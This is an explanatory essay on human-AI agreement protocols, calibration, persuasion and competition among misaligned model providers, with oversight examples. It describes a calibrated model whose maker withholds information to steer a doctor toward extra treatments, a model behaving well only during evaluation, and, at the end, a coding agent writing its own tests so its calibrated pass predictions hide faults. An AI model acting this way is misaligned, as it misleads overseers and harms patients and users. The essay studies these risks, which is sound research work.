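A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given the whole conversation so far. That is much harder to check than being right on average given only a message and its reply. If predictions are in tenths, there are 121 combinations of a message and a reply, but 161,051 possible conversations of five messages.

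Collina and colleagues show how to convert any existing model into one that approximately satisfies this condition, whatever the other party does. The model makes its usual prediction in the first round. For each later round, the method divides the doctor's possible replies into narrow ranges and assigns a separate copy of a simple forecasting algorithm to each range. Each copy learns only from outcomes on past days when the doctor's reply in that round was in its range. Over 10,000 days, one copy's predictions would need to change by at most about 201 in total, or 0.02 per day, to become perfectly calibrated.

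In this basic version, the patient's records affect only the first prediction. If patients arrive in no special order and the doctor is well calibrated, about 70% of those for whom she replies 0.7 will be ill, so the copy that handles this reply will settle near 0.7. The converted model therefore ends up repeating her answer. This is reasonable, since her answer already takes the model's first prediction into account, but it means the model adds little to the conversation after that prediction.

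The doctor can't be programmed to run such an algorithm, so for her the condition is an assumption about how she responds. If her responses don't meet it, they can undo the accuracy gained in the model's rounds.

### Why the conversation ends

The proof uses the squared-error rule behind Reconcile. For simplicity, suppose that both parties are exactly conversation-calibrated.

1. Take the days that reach a given round, and group them by the last message $v'$ and the reply $v$.
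2. The average outcome in each group is $v$, so replacing $v'$ with $v$ lowers the group's average squared error by $(v-v')^2$.
3. On days when the conversation continues, the two predictions are at least $\epsilon$ apart, so the reduction is at least $\epsilon^2$. On days when it ends, the error doesn't rise, and the prediction stays fixed from then on.
4. As long as more than a share $\delta$ of all days continue, average squared error over all days falls by at least $\epsilon^2\delta$ per round.
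5. Squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so this can happen in at most $1/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ rounds.

So on all but a share $\delta$ of days, the parties come within $\epsilon$ of each other after at most

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds. The final predictions are also at least as accurate on average as either party's first ones, and the longer the conversations go on, the larger the improvement has to be.

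For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the worst-case bound is 2,000 rounds, far more predictions than a doctor would exchange about one patient. The parties would reach it only if, in every round, they disagreed by barely 0.1 on barely 5% of days, which would lower the average squared error by only 0.0005. A move from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the average squared error on the patients whose prediction changed by 0.16, 16 times the minimum of 0.01 for a disagreement.

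The same argument limits the average length of a conversation. Each disagreement lowers squared error by at least 0.01 on average, so a conversation can have at most 100 disagreements per day on average. Exactly calibrated predictions never have a squared error above 0.25, which reduces this limit to about 25 per day and the 2,000 to about 500. These are still long conversations, and the theorem doesn't show that real ones would be short.

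The number of days required is a more serious problem. When calibration is only approximate, the formal bound is $2/(\epsilon^2\delta)$, or 4,000 rounds, and it applies once the number of days is of order $1/(\epsilon^6\delta^3)$. Ignoring constants, that is eight billion patients, more than any hospital will ever have, though still far better than a running time exponential in eight billion.

### Exchanging proposed actions

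Doctors usually discuss what to do rather than numerical probabilities. In another version of the protocol, each party keeps its forecast of the outcome private and tells the other only which action that forecast favors. They agree when each party, judging by its own forecast, finds the other's action at most $\epsilon$ worse than its own. A doctor who thinks the chance of disease is 0.9 can agree with a model that predicts 0.6 if treatment is the best action at both probabilities.

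The condition here combines conversation calibration with decision calibration. Each party's forecasts must be right on average for each combination of the action it proposes and the action the other party last proposed. With five possible treatments, there are only 25 combinations per round, however many outcomes the forecasts cover.

The proof now tracks utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the doctor rejects the model's proposal, her forecast implies that her own action is better by more than $\epsilon$. By the same reasoning as for decision calibration, her action really is better by more than $\epsilon$ on average. Average utility therefore rises by at least $\epsilon\delta$ per round as long as conversations continue on more than a share $\delta$ of days. This limits the number of rounds to about $1/(\epsilon\delta)$, or 200 for the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. The limit is ten times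 lower than before because each disagreement now changes the tracked quantity by $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon^2$.

This version also needs far less data. For a yes-or-no outcome and two actions, it needs roughly a million days of data, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. That number grows in proportion to the fifth power of the number of actions.

### Single conversations and larger groups

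These guarantees cover most days in a long series, while Aumann and Aaronson studied a single conversation. Collina and colleagues use the long-run guarantees to derive a result for a single conversation. Perfect Bayesians with a correct shared prior are conversation-calibrated in the long run. If the cases are independent draws from that prior, every day's conversation has the same distribution of lengths, so if most conversations in a long series are short, any one of them is probably short. Two such Bayesians agree on a single case within $3/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ messages with probability at least $1-\delta$, which matches Aaronson's result up to a constant.

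The protocol also extends to $n$ parties and takes at most $2n/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ rounds in total. One party, such as the doctor, must be conversation-calibrated toward each of the others separately, while the others need to be conversation-calibrated only toward her. No party has to be calibrated for all of the exponentially many combinations of the others' messages.

### Agreement without information

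Suppose the doctor and the model each see one random bit, and the outcome is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither bit alone helps predict the outcome, so both parties predict 0.5. They agree immediately and are perfectly calibrated, but neither has learned anything. Their squared error is 0.25, even though the two bits together determine the outcome.

A person and a model can also agree without combining the useful things each knows. In the parole example, suppose the model knows only each prisoner's age and an official knows only about convictions. The model predicts 0.65 for everyone under 25. If the official always repeats the model's number, she is conversation-calibrated, because 65% of the people in that group are arrested. They agree immediately, but their prediction makes no use of what she knows about convictions.

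Both cases lack information aggregation, which means reaching a prediction as good as one made with both parties' information pooled. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, including Roth, 2025) shows when agreement achieves this. Each party has a class of predictors that use only its own information, such as all linear functions of what it observes. The benchmark is the best predictor in a joint class, such as linear functions of everything that either party observes.

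They strengthen conversation calibration so that each party also has to use what it knows. Among the days with the same last message and the same reply, no predictor in the party's own class may do better than the reply. The official can no longer repeat 0.65, because she could do better by replying 0.8 for prisoners with a violent conviction and 0.5 for the others. When the model predicts 0.35, she has to reply 0.5 and 0.2, respectively.

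All four predictions now match the true rates, and squared error is 0.205, compared with about 0.216 after Reconcile.

### The weak-learning condition

This stronger requirement doesn't help with the two random bits, because neither party alone can improve on a prediction of 0.5. *Collaborative Prediction* therefore adds a weak-learning condition on the classes of predictors. For every distribution of cases, if some predictor in the joint class beats the best constant prediction, some predictor in at least one party's own class must beat it too. The improvement can be much smaller, but it must be at least some fixed function of the joint improvement.

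An example shows why this is enough. On the days when the parties agreed on 0.6, neither can improve on that prediction using its own class. If a joint predictor could, the weak-learning condition would imply that one of the parties could too, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for every other agreed value, so no predictor in the joint class does better overall.

In practice the parties agree only approximately, and in different rounds on different days. Final predictions collected from different rounds might not keep the property the argument relies on. The parties therefore continue for a fixed number of rounds each day, even after they agree. In at least one round, their predictions nearly match on most days, and later rounds hardly increase the error.

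The resulting guarantee requires no assumption about how the cases arise. The average squared error of the final predictions is at most that of the best joint predictor chosen in hindsight, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of days grows. The number of rounds per day must also grow, but more slowly than the number of days. For linear functions, halving the part of the bound that depends on conversation length takes 64 times as many rounds.

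The weak-learning condition holds when every joint predictor is the sum of a bounded function of one party's information and a bounded function of the other's. Linear functions with limited weights have this form. If such a sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of its two parts is too, and the party whose information that part depends on can use it.

The condition fails when the joint class contains products of the two parties' information, as in the example of the two random bits. The guarantee for linear functions still holds in that example, but it is useless because the best linear function of the two bits always predicts 0.5. A better proof can't fix this, because Collina and colleagues show that whenever the condition fails, there are cases in which neither party can improve the shared prediction but a joint predictor could.

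It also fails for linear functions with unlimited weights. Suppose one party measures only background noise, and the other measures the same noise plus a faint signal that determines the outcome. Subtracting the first measurement from the second reveals the signal, but if the signal is faint enough, the second party can barely use it alone. In one version of their example, the outcome is 1 or −1 and the noise is ten times as strong as the signal. The second party alone can reduce squared error only from 1 to about 0.99, while the two measurements together reduce it to 0.

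A similar example shows why the parties need a conversation. The first party measures only the noise, so its best prediction is always the same number, and combining that number with the second party's best prediction cannot remove the noise. But once the second party announces its prediction, the first can use its measurement to work out how much of that prediction is due to noise.

### Comparison with the substitutes condition

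Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner had already shown in 2023 that agreement between Bayesians implies accuracy if their information consists of substitutes, meaning that each party's information is worth no more when the other's is already available. In the parole example, learning a prisoner's age lowers squared error by 0.0225 whether or not one knows about his convictions, so the condition just holds. It fails for the noise measurement, which is very useful, but only in combination with the other party's information.

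Collina and colleagues prove that the weak-learning condition is strictly weaker than the substitutes condition when both are applied to classes of predictors. Linear functions with limited weights satisfy the weak-learning condition but do not always satisfy the substitutes condition. Under the substitutes condition, Bayesians who agree are as accurate as if they had pooled everything they know. The newer theorem has a weaker conclusion but applies to every prior. It shows that Bayesians who complete the protocol are, on average, at least as accurate as the best linear function with limited weights of their combined information.

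*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives a protocol that works under strictly weaker assumptions than either condition. It also shows that parties who exchange their best actions until they agree may send arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that a short exchange could solve. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) extends the question to many learning agents in a network where predictions flow in one direction.

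## What does this offer for human-AI collaboration and oversight?

Collina and colleagues designed their agreement protocol for situations such as a doctor using a diagnostic model. The model has learned from far more patients than she will ever see, so it may be more accurate on average, but she will still sometimes be right to overrule it. The protocol gives a hospital an alternative to making her follow the model or letting her ignore it.

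They compare the protocol to multi-agent debate, a technique in which several language models read one another's answers, revise their own, and pass the result to a judge. In the protocol, the true outcome takes the place of the judge. They think their framework could help explain why debating models reach consensus and become more accurate, and that their calibration methods could improve such debates. Both techniques assume that everyone acts in good faith.

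### Exchanging probabilities or actions

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, which Roth coauthored, studied what the parties should tell each other. They begin with a puzzle in which the parties have to combine their information one piece at a time. Suppose Ann and Ben are deciding whether to bet on an event at even odds. Three coin flips, each recorded as $+1$ or $-1$, determine its probability:

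$$p = 0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

Ann sees the first and third flips and Ben sees the second. If the flips are $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, the probability is 0.45 and they shouldn't bet.

If they exchange probabilities, Ann starts at 0.70, because the terms that depend on Ben's flip average to zero. Ben can tell from 0.70 that the first flip was $+1$, and his own flip brings him to 0.55. Ann then works out his flip and arrives at 0.45, the right answer.

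If they exchange only actions, Ann proposes betting. Ben is at 0.55, so he proposes betting too. But he would also have proposed betting at 0.85, so Ann learns nothing about his flip and stays at 0.70. They agree on a bet they shouldn't make, and this mistake happens in a quarter of all cases.

Shi and colleagues prove that this continues for any number of flips, provided the first weight is larger than the second. Every proposed action just repeats the first flip. If the parties exchange probabilities instead, and different sequences of flips always lead to different probabilities, each probability adds one more flip until they have combined everything they know. So exchanging actions is easier for people and takes fewer rounds, but the parties can quickly agree on an action without having shared what they know.

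Probabilities help only if the listener can interpret them. Shi and colleagues model a biased speaker who should say $p_k$, after hearing $p_{k-1}$, but instead reports

$$r_k = 0.5 + c\,(p_k - 0.5) + \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - 0.5).$$

The speaker is overconfident if $c$ is above 1 and underconfident if it is below 1. A positive $\lambda$ represents sycophancy, a pull toward what the other party just said. If Ben has $c = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, he reports 0.725 instead of 0.55. Ann expects either 0.55 or 0.85, and 0.725 is closer to 0.85, so she infers the wrong result for his flip.

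A correction learned from past cases can fix this. Among cases in which Ann said 0.70 and Ben replied 0.725, the event happened 55% of the time, so the correction would replace 0.725 with 0.55. It has to use both the current message and the previous one, because the size of the pull depends on the previous message.

### The maze experiments

The researchers then used a maze task that Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2025. Two agents have to get through a 6×6 maze. Each has a map with half of the cells hidden, but together the maps show the whole maze. The agents exchange messages about the next move for up to four rounds, and they succeed only if they get every move right.

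Small neural networks trained for the task became steadily more successful over the rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions. Success collapsed when the researchers added both biases to the probabilities, but a correction based on the current and previous messages restored nearly all of it.

They also tested four of OpenAI's language models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano) on 30 mazes, with 10 runs of each maze. Stating probabilities worked slightly better than exchanging actions for GPT-4.1-mini, and about as well or worse for the other three. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities. With this correction, every model's success rate after four rounds was at least double its rate with uncorrected probabilities, but still far below that of the networks trained on mazes.

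Part of this gain had little to do with communication. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any prediction favoring up or left with a 50% chance each of down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this did about as well as the learned correction. For GPT-5, the learned correction was slightly better after several rounds, which is modest evidence that it captured more than the mazes' bias toward down and right.

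Another way to get probabilities is to ask a model the same question ten times and count its answers. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did, but it didn't help GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers were often overconfident. Sending the other agent the full written response, including the reasoning, brought success close to zero for both models. Yet GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map, so it probably had trouble using the other agent's long messages.

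### Whether people would meet the conditions

Both parties in these experiments were AI models, and newer models are now available. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* contains proofs but no experiments. Neither paper shows whether a doctor's replies would be conversation-calibrated, meaning right on average given her reply and the model's last message.

She might fail if she moves her reply toward the model's prediction to avoid seeming stubborn. Suppose the model predicts 0.3, her own evidence suggests 0.7, and she replies 0.5. If 70% of such patients are ill, her reply is 0.2 too low. Shi and colleagues modeled this same pull toward the other party's number.

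The same correction can be applied to a person's estimates or a model's, so a hospital could in principle learn that a doctor's estimate of 0.5 should be read as 0.7 when the model has just predicted 0.3. The hospital would need many past cases with the same doctor, and her bias would have to stay the same after she learned about the correction. If she repeats the model's number every time, no correction can recover what she knew.

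If they exchanged actions, she wouldn't have to give numbers. The hospital could still check whether refusing was better on average among the patients for whom the model proposed treatment and she refused. But as the coin-flip puzzle shows, proposed actions can leave out information that the other party needs.

### How a calibrated model can still steer its users

The good-faith assumption matters even when a model's predictions are calibrated. Suppose 30% of patients are ill, a model can identify them perfectly, and its maker profits from every treatment. The doctor treats anyone whose chance of illness is above 0.45, and, as before, treatment is worth the outcome minus that threshold. If the model predicted 1 for the ill patients and 0 for the others, the doctor would treat 30% of patients and gain 0.165 per patient, averaged over all patients.

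But the maker can do better for itself with a model that predicts 0.5 for all the ill patients and for an equal number of healthy ones picked at random, and 0 for everyone else. Now she treats 60% of patients and gains only 0.03 per patient.

These predictions are perfectly calibrated, because half of the patients given 0.5 are ill and none of those given 0 are. The doctor has no swap regret either, since treating is right on average at 0.5 and not treating is right at 0. Her loss comes from information the model left out. Squared error rises from 0 to 0.15, but she would see this as a sign of a problem only if she knew better predictions were possible.

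This is an example of Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In their model, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and chooses the rule that leads the receiver to act as the sender wants. The usual theory assumes both sides know the full probability distribution, which is unrealistic when each case has thousands of features.

*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) removed that assumption. Its algorithm uses past data to learn a predictor that is nearly the best for the sender among the decision-calibrated predictors in a chosen class. The amount of data it needs doesn't depend on how many kinds of cases there are. With a single user, the sender does about as well as one who knew the full distribution and had to choose from the same class. The paper's examples are benign, such as a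 government agency whose climate forecasts encourage farmers to grow a wider variety of crops.

Decision calibration limits how far the model's maker can steer the doctor. At least 45% of the patients she treats must be ill on average, so the maker can't get her to treat more than two-thirds of all patients. If she is conversation-calibrated, her reply is at least as accurate on average as the model's last prediction, whatever goal the model was built to serve. Neither condition requires the model to share all the information it has.

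### Competition among models with different aims

If no single model can be trusted to reveal what it knows, using several might help. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when a user can do as well with several misaligned models as with one that shares her goals exactly. Roth is a coauthor. They assume that some mix of the models' goals comes close to the user's. If $u$ is her utility and $U_i$ is the utility of provider $i$, there must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that sum to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action $a$ and outcome $y$

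$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

For example, suppose several drug companies offer diagnostic models. Each company wants patients to get better but also wants doctors to prescribe its own drug. If the doctor has to choose one of their drugs, the companies' biases cancel out in the average. The guarantees hold even if nobody knows the weights in that average.

Each provider commits to a rule for how its model will converse, for example by releasing a model with fixed weights. The user sees these rules and decides how to use the models. The analysis looks at Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule. Suppose that a single perfectly aligned model could always lead the user to her best action, which would earn her an expected utility of $U^*$. The proof that she gets nearly as much in any equilibrium is short:

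1. If any one provider switched to the aligned model's rule, the user would get at least $U^*$. She would take the same actions whichever provider switched.
2. No provider would gain by switching, so each provider's utility after its own switch is no higher than its utility now.
3. The weighted average of the providers' utilities is therefore no higher after a switch than it is now.
4. That average tracks the user's utility to within $\epsilon$, apart from the constant. So her utility now is at least $U^* - 2\epsilon$.

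A second version allows the user to learn only approximately how good each action is. She reports her beliefs honestly and chooses with a little randomness, and the two sides' information must be substitutes. Its bound is far from practical, because with two actions and a 1% chance of failing to agree, keeping just one of the error terms below 0.1 takes roughly $4 \times 10^{16}$ rounds of conversation.

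In the third, simpler version, the user picks the provider that is best for her after an evaluation period and uses only that one, much as a hospital might choose a supplier. She again gets at least $U^* - 2\epsilon$, where $U^*$ is now what a perfectly aligned model could achieve for her, even if her best action would achieve more.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can be closer to a user than any single model. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would and treated these ratings as the user's utility. They then created 100 imperfect copies by rewording the instructions. The best mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single copy. In a similar test with average human movie ratings, the reduction was 71%. A simple average did worse than the best single model on the movies, so the choice of weights matters. On public-opinion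 surveys, mixes of language models' answers matched individual people better than any one model across a wide range of questions.

These tests measure average error, while the condition limits the largest error over all actions and outcomes. The third guarantee only requires the mix to be close on average in the situations that actually arise. Rewording one model's instructions is also likely to produce different errors from those made by rival companies' models. The researchers simulated a small version of the competition, and the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts.

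The condition fails when all the providers share a bias. If every provider gains $b$ whenever a doctor prescribes something rather than nothing, every mix of their goals has the same bias, however many providers there are. The smallest possible $\epsilon$ is then $b/2$, and the theorem guarantees only that the user loses at most $b$.

The proofs also assume that all the providers have the same information, so any of them could offer what an aligned model would. If only one company has the crucial data, its rivals can't put pressure on it by offering to reveal that data. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its strategy alone, but this doesn't rule out gains for providers that commit to a joint plan. The user must also know how each model will behave after she chooses it, so the third guarantee could fail if a model behaves well only during the evaluation.

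In AI safety via debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue and each has the sole objective of being declared the winner. Here, by contrast, the providers care about what the user does. Roth lists a 2026 follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, which won a best paper award at an ICLR workshop. He also lists a recent manuscript on delegating authorization to misaligned agents.

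### Agreement across many tasks

A useful assistant would have to agree with people about many things. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how the cost of agreement grows with the number of tasks $M$, the number of agents $N$ and the number of possible states of each task $D$. The agents are cooperative and perfectly rational, but they don't start with the same prior. They have to come within $\epsilon$ of one another on every task, with a total chance of failure of at most $\delta$. Nayebi's protocol needs a number of messages on the order of

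$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\epsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The first term comes from arriving at a common prior, and the second comes from reaching agreement once the agents have one. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a task, $D$ is about $10^{30}$. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face further exponential slowdowns.

Nayebi also proves that for some tasks any protocol must exchange at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\epsilon)$ bits, because every pair of agents has to agree on every task. This is a barrier if the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. But for ten agents, a thousand tasks and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it comes to only about 330,000 bits, ignoring constants, which is less than a small photo. With the same values and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term of the upper bound alone is $4 \times 10^{20}$ messages. The communication actually needed could lie anywhere between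 these bounds, and the lower bound doesn't depend on $D$.

The doctor and the model avoid the work of building a common prior because they learn the true outcome after each case. With this feedback, both can calibrate their predictions without knowing what the other believed at the start. Nayebi's agents, by contrast, learn only from each other's messages.

### When nobody can check the outcome

The protocols are best suited to predictions people can check soon, such as whether a biopsy will find cancer or whether a machine will fail this week. A hospital can then measure errors, correct the doctor's and the model's predictions, and notice if the corrections stop working.

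Delay makes this harder, because the parole board in the earlier example waits 18 months to learn whether police arrested a released prisoner, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The board also never learns what would have happened if it had released the prisoners it kept. If the board follows the model, the model's predictions determine which outcomes the board sees.

Some questions that matter for oversight may never have a recorded outcome. For example, a reviewer may not find out whether an AI system's research plan was the best available or whether its code contains a hidden flaw. She could use an expert's later verdict as the outcome, but then calibration would mean matching the expert's verdicts on average, including the mistaken ones.

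An AI system may also be able to influence the outcome that people use to check it. Suppose a coding agent writes a program and the tests for it, and predicts a 95% chance that the program will pass. If its programs pass 95% of the time, the prediction is perfectly calibrated. A reviewer who trusts it will have no regret as measured by the tests, even if the tests miss the program's faults.
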